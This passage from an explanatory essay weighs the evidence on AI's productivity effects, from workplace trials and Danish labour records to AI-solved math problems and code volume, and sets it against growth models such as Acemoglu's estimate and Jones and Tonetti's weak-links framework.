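Releases rose so much less because people still had to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If code and review have equal weight at a stage, doubling the code without adding review raises output there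 by about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

In a note, METR uses the same kind of reasoning to interpret an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day as a gain of somewhat more than twofold per researcher.

### From a faster task to a better week

In an ordinary office job, simple multiplication explains most of the drop from the percentage of time AI saves on a task to the percentage it saves over a week. If AI can help with a quarter of a 40-hour week, or ten hours, and cuts the time for that work by 40%, it saves four hours. If the worker then spends a third of that saving checking what the AI produced, two hours and 40 minutes remain, which is 6.7% of the week.

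How much output rises depends on how the worker uses the hours AI saves. If they all go into equally useful work, output rises about 7%. If half go into unnecessary meetings or reports, it rises less than 4%.

The share of hours AI can help with matters most in this example. With the same saving and checking, an AI that could help with three quarters of the week would free 20% of it. A better model can raise output by saving more time on tasks it already helps with or by helping with new ones, but a trial of a single task can detect only the first effect.

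How much to subtract for checking depends on what a study measured. Noy and Zhang timed the whole job, including editing, so subtracting another third would count the writer's own checking twice. It would still be right to subtract the time a manager or client later spends on the draft.

Accounting for quality can raise or lower the estimated gain from AI. In Merali's second trial, expert graders gave work done with AI 3.9 points out of seven, compared with 3.3 for work done without it, an improvement that measuring time alone would miss. But *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents raise productivity while harming people's understanding, which could make the program slower to repair months later.

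### The Danish records

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have the best data from outside experiments. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development.

Chatbot users said they saved 2.8% of their working hours. The figure was 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, and 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not. A survey of American workers by Bick, Blandin and Deming found savings of 5.4%. These figures could be too high if people misjudge their savings as badly as the developers in METR's study did.

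The typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and users spent 2.2% of their hours on one. Each hour with the chatbot therefore saved about an hour and a quarter. In Noy and Zhang's trial, three minutes spent getting a draft saved ten. If the Danish users had saved time at the same rate, they would have saved about 7% of their hours. Savings were smaller in the workplace than in the trial partly because people rarely used the chatbot and partly because it saved them less time when they did.

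Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, followed workers until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours. Even daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day earned no more than they otherwise would have. Early-career jobs declined in these workers' occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

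The study could find no change in earnings or recorded hours even if workers produced more. In their earlier paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, a 2.8% time saving would raise earnings by less than 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect. Recorded hours need not fall either, because 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. The records are still evidence against the idea that chatbots had transformed these jobs by the end of 2024, but they can't be used to tell whether agents have done so since.

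AI itself created some of the new work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of its output or handling ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI. A survey that asks users how much time they save doesn't count this extra work.

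Chatbot users did change occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job compared with non-users. Those who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. AI may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people who have just changed jobs also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

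### Were earlier office machines different?

Earlier machines also produced large gains on single tasks. In Burroughs's 1909 test, an adding machine raised a clerk's output per hour by 500%, far more than AI did in any of the trials above. The gain applied only to sums, so its effect on a clerk's weekly output depended on how much of the week the clerk spent adding.

Evidence on whole jobs is much thinner for that era, and the best-known studies measured wages. In 1993, Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more than those who didn't. In 1997, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke disputed that computers were the reason. Humlum and Vestergaard see the same pattern in Denmark, where chatbot users earn 4–9% more than similar colleagues but already did before ChatGPT existed.

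So far, AI's effect on wages looks like that of computers in the 1980s. We can't tell from wages whether AI raises output per worker faster than computers did, because much of the gain may never reach workers' pay. If there is a difference, it more likely comes from the share of a job that AI can do, which was never large for an adding machine.

### What employers have done with it

Employers took up chatbots quickly. By late 2024, 43% of the Danish workers said their employers encouraged them to use the tools, and only 6% reported a ban. Where employers offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 28% of workers used a chatbot daily, compared with 7% where employers offered none of these. Companies did not make these offers at random, so part of the difference may be because some firms and workers were already keener on chatbots.

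Use has grown since. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *How Organizations Use AI* that ChatGPT's text output for OpenAI's business customers, measured in tokens, rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, output rose nearly fourfold. If the time saved had grown in proportion to that fourfold increase, a 2.8% saving would have become 11% in nine months. The usage data don't show that it did, and people probably turned to the most valuable uses first, so later uses may have saved less time.

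Firms report smaller gains from AI than their workers do. A 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that generative AI was widely used, but managers saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker. Similarly, in a 2024 survey that *Vibe Coding* describes, developers expected personal gains from AI, but their organisations were delivering less software, and what they delivered was less stable.

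In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026), Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues blame workflows designed before AI and, like David, draw a parallel with early factory electrification. Suppose a report takes one day to write and nine days to get approved. An AI that halves the writing time gets the report out only 5% sooner. The writer can start the next report half a day earlier, but if the approvers are already busy, the extra reports wait in the queue.

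## Mathematics, software and science, where output can be counted

Finished work doesn't have to wait for a person to review it if a computer can check it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. They have also kept lists of open problems for decades, so researchers can compare how many the field solved before AI with how many it has solved since. Software releases and experimental science papers can also be counted, but a person usually has to judge whether they are any good.

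### The hundred most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted the solutions to the top 100. AI systems and mathematicians, often working together, solved 32 of them in the six months before the analysis appeared in early December 2026. That is more than in the whole of 1992–2025, when the best single year produced four.

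The earlier total was therefore at most 31 in 34 years, or less than one a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken about 35 years. They actually took half a year, a jump of more than 34 years. That is well above the ten that AI Impacts counts as substantial, though the size of the jump depends on the baseline.

| Assumed earlier rate | Years needed for 32 solutions | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
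| Average of 1992–2025 (at most 0.9 a year) | At least 35 | At least 34 |
| Twice that average | At least 17 | At least 17 |
| The record year, repeated every year (4 a year) | 8 | 7.5 |

Only the last baseline brings the jump below the threshold, and it assumes that mathematicians could have matched their best year every year.

The most famous of the recent solutions is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places all of them on the strip's centre line. Until the autumn of 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a 199-page proof by an OpenAI model, released in October, that cleared an eighth of the strip on each side. About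 six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The announcement took up four pages and the Lean proof 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

A count of solved problems gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem on the list. It also leaves out partial results like the one in October, however hard they were.

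### Could the choice of problems explain the jump?

Lists of well-known problems can distort the history of a field. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and are probably more likely to remember one solved recently.

Ranking problems by mentions could introduce similar errors. A problem that someone solved in 1995 has had thirty fewer years to collect mentions as an open problem, so it may rank too low to be on the list, which would make the human record look worse than it was. A problem that AI solved in July may rank higher because so many people wrote about the solution.

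These errors would have to be very large to explain the result. The jump would fall below ten years only if mathematicians had solved about three problems of this rank a year, or 104 between 1992 and 2025. The count was at most 31, so the ranking would have to have missed about 70% of the comparable human solutions.

A large wave of apparent proofs also shows up in a list ranked on different grounds, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs and judging which was more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, all published on a single day. The list is evidence that the recent wave is large, but it can't provide a baseline because ProofAtlas has no figures for how quickly people used to solve such problems.

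Koucký and Rozhoň are building a more careful record for theoretical computer science, the *TCS500 benchmark*. They include only problems that were open on 1 January 2026, and for each one they estimate the probability that a public solution exists and the date of the earliest solution. But the list includes problems solved since January, so hindsight could still have influenced which ones they chose.

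Incomplete records make it harder to count when less famous problems were solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems, and AI's greatest mathematical successes up to the summer of 2026 were in solving them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On the main online list, 111 problems changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. By September 2026, 576 of the list's 1,221 problems were resolved, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The increase in resolved problems includes both new proofs and old ones that were rediscovered. This should matter much less for the hundred most-discussed problems, because specialists would rarely overlook a solution to one of them.

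### What the attempts cost

The count could also have risen because people and companies put more effort into these problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release and published results on 372. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved about 234 of these (63%) and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

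If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved, far less than a mathematician's annual salary. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model and checking the results. It probably also leaves out the proof about the Riemann strip, which OpenAI did not produce by its standard procedure.

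About 6% of the attempts led to a full solution. OpenAI had published ten mathematical results around the start of August, each at a claimed cost of under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many attempts failed. A commenter at Understanding AI had guessed a similar success rate, 1% to 5% at most. OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in another announcement, presumably for a more favourable set of problems.

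A low success rate matters much less for a machine than for a person. A mathematician who attempts ten such problems in a career, with a 6% chance at each, has slightly better than even odds of solving none. A company can have a model attempt thousands at once. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new method as pasting the problem into a chatbot and waiting an hour or two.

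Even so, some of the jump comes from where AI companies direct their effort. Mathematicians divide their time between famous conjectures, obscure ones, new theory and students, but AI companies get far more publicity from famous conjectures. Mathematicians accuse the companies of treating their field as "an advertising opportunity" in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which opposes an AI mathematics contest at Caltech. The count of famous problems solved therefore probably exaggerates how much faster mathematics as a whole is progressing.

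### Running out of good problems

The evidence is against the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly where a single counterexample can settle the question. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

The supply of problems is a more serious limit. At most 64 of the top 100 are still open, after the 32 recent solutions and at least four earlier ones. At the current pace, all of them would be solved within a year, though the hardest would probably come last. The count must therefore flatten soon even if AI keeps improving, so it can show a jump in the level of output but is nearly useless for telling whether growth has permanently sped up.

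New problems will not necessarily replace the ones AI solves. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up the good open problems, which are much rarer than open problems in general. He compares the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an open problem by asking for some very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach mathematicians nothing.

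It is also unclear how much of the new mathematics people can use. Researchers can build on a theorem once it is proved, and four other papers in the October release already cite the result on the Riemann strip. But they need to understand a proof to use its methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical application for any of the October results, but expects that some would follow if the right mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 cases. AI systems might also do that work, in which case the pace of applications would no longer depend on human understanding.

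### Forty-five times as much code

Lines of code are even easier to count than proofs, but more code is not always better. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the amended filing shows that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

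The two figures are hard to reconcile. If both measured lines of code and Claude wrote exactly 90%, each engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic engineer who hadn't written a line in five months. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for engineers to write no more by hand than in 2024. Either the true share is far above 90%, or the filing measures the share by number of contributions and the volume by lines of code.

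The volume of code also rose suspiciously fast. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that their output had risen only about fourfold. Useful work is unlikely to have risen more than another fivefold by the next quarter. Agents may have started writing much longer code, or the two figures may cover different kinds of code.

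AI's share of a company's code is an even weaker guide to output. Google's share was 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% by 2026, according to TechSpot. That increase could mean that Google's total output of code tripled, if its engineers kept writing the same amount by hand, or that it didn't change at all, if AI replaced their work line for line.

There is less evidence on finished software. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it. These figures measure how much people use agents. The best evidence on what people ship with them is still the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which releases rose far less than commits.

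Releases are an imperfect measure too. A developer can split one large update into three small ones, or publish an app that nobody installs. Extra releases can also be needed just to fix new defects. If a team goes from ten releases a year to thirteen, but four of the thirteen only repair faults that AI introduced, it has shipped 30% more releases but one fewer useful update than before.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

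The main survey of AI in science comes from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample came from online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

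Scientists spend some of the saved time checking what AI produces. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who works 40 hours a week, saves seven and spends a quarter of the saving on checking keeps 5.25 hours, or 13% of the week. This would raise output by about 15% if the rest of the research could keep up.

Testing often doesn't keep up with new hypotheses. About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

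Discovery can continue while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to generate ten hypotheses a month and test them all. With AI, it generates fifteen and tests eleven. The backlog grows by four a month, but the laboratory runs 10% more tests. It may also learn more from each test by choosing the eleven most promising hypotheses. This gain depends on the quality of the new ideas, which the survey did not measure. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*), but about half of the respondents said AI encourages them to pick safer projects.

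AI makes the number of papers, the obvious measure of whether science has sped up, less reliable. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, so the number of papers could rise because scientists write faster, without any increase in findings. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, so counting papers instead of problems would nearly double the apparent output.

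Gains to individual scientists may not add up to an equal gain for science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI tools increase scientists' individual impact while narrowing the range of topics studied across science. If more people work on the same questions, each may publish more while their results increasingly overlap. Publication records also lag behind the research, so they could miss a recent acceleration.

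In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were all on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is unsurprising and is weak evidence of whether discovery has already sped up.

### Cheap and expensive checks

How quickly AI speeds up a field seems to depend heavily on how easy the AI's output is to check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will gain first for this reason. A person reading the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line a second would need more than six months without sleep, but a computer can check it. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem, which is a much smaller job. The statement of the October result on the Riemann strip is nine lines long.

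Proofs without a Lean certificate take far more work to check. Of the 372 October results, 42% came with a complete certificate, which leaves about 216 without one. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. If an expert needed two weeks to check each proof, checking all 216 would take about eight years of expert time. In their open letter about the Caltech contest, mathematicians object that they have to do this checking without pay or credit.

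Some qualities of software are easier to check than others. An automated test can show in seconds whether a program gives the expected answer, but only for behaviour that someone thought to test. Finding out whether customers want the program takes longer.

Some sciences are closer to mathematics. Codreanu notes that computational fields can test a hypothesis entirely on a computer, though they still need good data and may need simulations that take a lot of computing power. In biology, researchers usually have to test a predicted protein function in a laboratory, and those experiments don't get easier when predictions do.

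Robots can do some of this work, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

AI can still speed up particular laboratory steps. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers cut the time to purify one kind of protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests AI could also find suitable patients for clinical trials more quickly by searching health records. A trial that has to follow each patient for two years would fill up sooner, but it would still have to run for two years after the last patient joined.

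## How cheaper thinking becomes total output, and what limits it

Many kinds of production include a step that better machines can't speed up, like the years of follow-up in a clinical trial. These steps help explain why cheap computing changed total output so little. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". American output per hour slightly more than doubled between 1973 and 2019.

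Whether cheap thinking will raise total output more than cheap calculation did depends on how much of production consists of thinking and how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

### Plenty of one input and a shortage of the rest

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use about σ% more of it relative to them. Suppose its relative price falls by 99%. With an elasticity of 2, firms use 10,000 times as much thinking per unit of other inputs, and their relative spending on it rises to 100 times its earlier level. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only ten times as much, and their relative spending on it falls by 90%.

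A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs. With thinking (T) at 30% of inputs and everything else (X) at 70%, the standard version is:

Y = [0.3 × T^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.7 × X^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

X includes physical work, machines, land, materials and energy. T and X both start at one, so output does too. (When σ is one, the formula is undefined and economists use its limit, T^0.3 × X^0.7.) The table shows what happens if thinking becomes so cheap that the economy uses far more of it but no more of anything else.

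| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Thinking's share of income at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 104 | 93% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, extra thinking can raise output to at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times its starting level, because the other inputs run short. The first tenfold rise in thinking produces 86% of that possible gain.

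Programmers know this ceiling as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If the part of a program that takes 30% of its running time runs s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole program runs 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/s) times as fast. The production function reduces to this expression when σ is 0.5.

A ceiling of 43% is still high by historical standards. Reaching it in ten years would add 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, a clear break from the old trend. Reaching it in thirty years would add 1.2 points. Output would stay near its trend only if the gains arrived slowly or thinking were a small part of production. If thinking made up 3% of inputs instead of 30%, unlimited thinking would raise output by only 3% at the same elasticity.

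An AI can be an excellent substitute for a human thinker even if thinking in general is a poor substitute for hospital beds or building sites. The elasticity in the table measures how well thinking of any kind, human or machine, substitutes for everything else. The total of human and machine thinking that MacAskill and Moorhouse use can therefore grow explosively, as they expect, without output doing the same.

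### What it would take for growth to explode

Nordhaus, who compiled the long price series for computing, also asked when falling computing costs could make an economy's growth accelerate without limit. In his model, this requires an elasticity of substitution above one between information capital (such as computers and software) and the other inputs, which are all treated as labour.

If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and other inputs is above one, firms keep shifting towards information capital as it improves, and its share of income approaches 100%. Its improvement accounts for more and more of total growth. The economy also produces information capital, so faster growth supplies more of it, which speeds up growth further. If the elasticity is below one, information capital's share of income shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than labour.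 If it is exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate.

Even with a high elasticity, the take-off can be slow. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and machines that improve 10% a year. Growth took about 70 years to become extremely fast, so several decades of ordinary growth would not prove that the elasticity is low. By year 80, wages were growing 200% a year because labour received a tiny share of an enormous total income.

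Consumers can also limit the effect of cheap thinking by spending their money on other things. In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it ever did. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying the expensive services, those services take a growing share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

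Suppose productivity grows 20% a year in information services and 1% in everything else. If each accounts for half of spending, overall productivity grows 10.5% a year. If information services become so cheap that they fall to a tenth of spending, overall growth drops to 2.9%, even though neither sector has slowed down.

Nordhaus looked for this effect in American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services between 1929 and 2012. Those whose prices fell fastest mostly took a slightly smaller share of spending, as the cost disease implies, but this lowered the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year. As a group, six kinds of information and communication products took a rising share as they became cheaper. AI resembles these more than it does the average product, so the result for all 89 is weak evidence about how people will spend on AI. Demand alone can't produce unlimited growth,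 because at most it can raise the growth of total consumption to that of the fastest-improving sector.

### Acemoglu's estimate, and the same sum with newer numbers

The production function describes where an economy might end up. For the next ten years, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a simpler method based on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. When one activity becomes slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of total costs. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplied four numbers:

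- about 20% of work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could affect;
- AI would be worth using for 23% of those tasks within ten years;
- it would save 27% of the labour cost of each one;
- labour makes up roughly 53% of their total cost.

The product, 0.66%, is the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Two of the four inputs are out of date. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, in which machines interpret images. Setting up such a system for one workplace can cost a lot, whereas a firm can rent a language model for cents. The 27% is the average from two early chatbot trials, one on writing tasks and the other in customer support.

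Anthropic has newer figures, though they come from its own users. In *Estimating productivity gains*, Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated that AI cut the time per task by 80%. A later study, Anthropic (2026), found that Claude succeeded at 67% of tasks in its chat service and 49% of tasks sent directly by customers' software. The table puts these numbers into Acemoglu's formula, using the 67% success rate as the share of tasks for which AI is worth using and leaving the other two inputs unchanged.

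| Version | Share of affected tasks where AI is worth using | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| New saving only | 23% | 80% | 2.0% |
| New share only | 67% | 27% | 1.9% |
| Both | 67% | 80% | 5.7% |

The two assumptions contribute about equally to the small original result, and replacing both makes it almost nine times as large. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's, attributes the difference in their results to the gain per task, but that explains only about half of the difference in this calculation. A gain of 5.7% over ten years is a little under 0.6 points a year, close to the 0.7 points that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated in 2024 when they challenged some of Acemoglu's choices.

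Claude's estimate of its own usefulness may be unreliable, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to do well. But its 80% time saving, discounted by its 67% success rate, comes to 54%, which is close to the 56% implied by Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers. Those workers reported saving an hour and a quarter for every hour they spent with a chatbot.

How the savings are added up now matters too. Acemoglu counts an 80% saving as 0.8, which is accurate only if people do no more of a task once it becomes cheaper. Anthropic counts it as the logarithm of a fivefold speed-up, or 1.6, which assumes an elasticity of one. For a saving of 27%, the two methods give 0.27 and 0.31, so the choice made little difference in 2024, but it now doubles the result.

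Anthropic calculates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, or 1.0–1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks. The estimate also depends on how well the tasks within a job can replace one another. A teacher, for example, may prepare lessons much faster with AI but spend just as long in the classroom. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the 1.8 points fall to 0.7–0.9, and if it is 1.5, they rise to 2.2–2.6.

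The estimate is even more sensitive to which tasks Anthropic includes. Anthropic counts only those that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including rarer ones would raise the gain from 1.8 points to about 5, because AI would then affect much more of the economy. Acemoglu's 20%, which is constant throughout the table, is therefore probably the most important number to update. If better models doubled it to 40%, every result in the table would also double.

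### Weak links

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti think an economy is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines or computers could not have made up for it. In their model, from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is only 0.3.

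They ask what would happen if machines could do some of these tasks in unlimited quantities. If the tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that all the thinking work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up one third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise GDP by about 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5 and by 238% if it is 0.75.

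The 19% is too pessimistic in one important way, because it assumes that people who used to do thinking work stop working and that the other two thirds of the economy stays unchanged. If they moved to the remaining tasks, with enough equipment to be as productive as the people already there, those tasks would get 50% more inputs and GDP would rise by 78%. The gain therefore depends as much on where people go next as on what the machines can do. In practice it would probably fall between 19% and 78%, since a redundant analyst may not make a good electrician.

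Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. A firm usually automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task that people were hardly getting better at. By their estimate, machines in American private business improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated.

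These figures rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly businesses automated their work. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. This would change the historical accounting but not the general argument.

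Their simulations of the future also let automation speed up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

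If people had to do even 5% of tasks forever, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that may need people for several decades are caring for a confused patient through the night and running a kindergarten class.

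*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Part of the disagreement is about timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects AI to automate tasks earlier than Jones assumes. Someone could accept the entire model and still reach that forecast by assuming a faster schedule.

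### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see the ability of people and organisations to change as the scarce input. They criticise what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome organisational and regulatory obstacles. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them.

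Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Many determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the usual objection that AI may find drugs faster, but that clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They then ask whether testing could become faster too, for instance by simulating part of it on a computer. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. Instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six, and halving the testing time would cut it to three. Reforming trials would therefore save three years, almost as much as the four saved by instant discovery.

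Some of the delay is by choice. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. A country that changed such rules could get more output from the same models.

Rothschild and colleagues identify four obstacles to businesses handing work over to agents. Companies can't yet say who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Their data are often too messy for machines to use reliably. Their systems are designed for people to read screens and fill in forms. And managers with quarterly targets would rather speed up an existing process than pay to replace it.

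One reply is that these obstacles exist because AI does only part of the work. An agent that could do an entire job wouldn't need a colleague to approve its drafts, and a new company of such agents would have no old processes to rebuild. Rothschild and colleagues themselves expect established firms to put off the expensive changes only until a competitor without old systems shows what is possible.

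Amdahl's law supports this reply. If AI cuts the time for half of a job to nothing, the worker can finish twice as many jobs. At 90% it is ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times. Nordhaus gives the example of an airliner's crew, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also stresses that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Both sides should therefore expect modest gains while AI does half of the work, so those gains can't show which side is right about the rest.

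AI was still far from doing whole jobs at the end of 2025. Anthropic found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in its earlier research. The share of a job's tasks that AI covers can differ greatly from the share of working time. Claude could help with half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not with the laboratory work that takes up most of the time. It covered two of a data-entry clerk's nine tasks, but one of them was entering data, which is most of the job.

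Agents have improved since then, but Epoch AI's recent trial of models on its own office work suggests that even the best fall short of a competent employee. Kapoor and colleagues also had agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers outright. These findings are about current models and are weak evidence about the models of 2028.

Agents that can do whole jobs could eliminate the queue for approvals inside a company, but they could do little about a patient's recovery time or the hours concrete takes to set. Mathematics has hardly any physical delays like these, and AI had an enormous effect there within months. Mathematics is therefore a good guide to what machines can do alone, but we can infer little from it about how quickly they can change a hospital.

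### Evidence on the elasticity

Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution are for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues, covering many studies, whose preferred estimate is 0.3, an estimate of 0.4–0.5 by Young, and one of 0.5–0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. Nordhaus's estimate for the whole economy was close to one and could not be reliably distinguished from it. If thinking makes up 30% of inputs, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 1.17 when the elasticity is 0.3 and by 7.9 when it is one.

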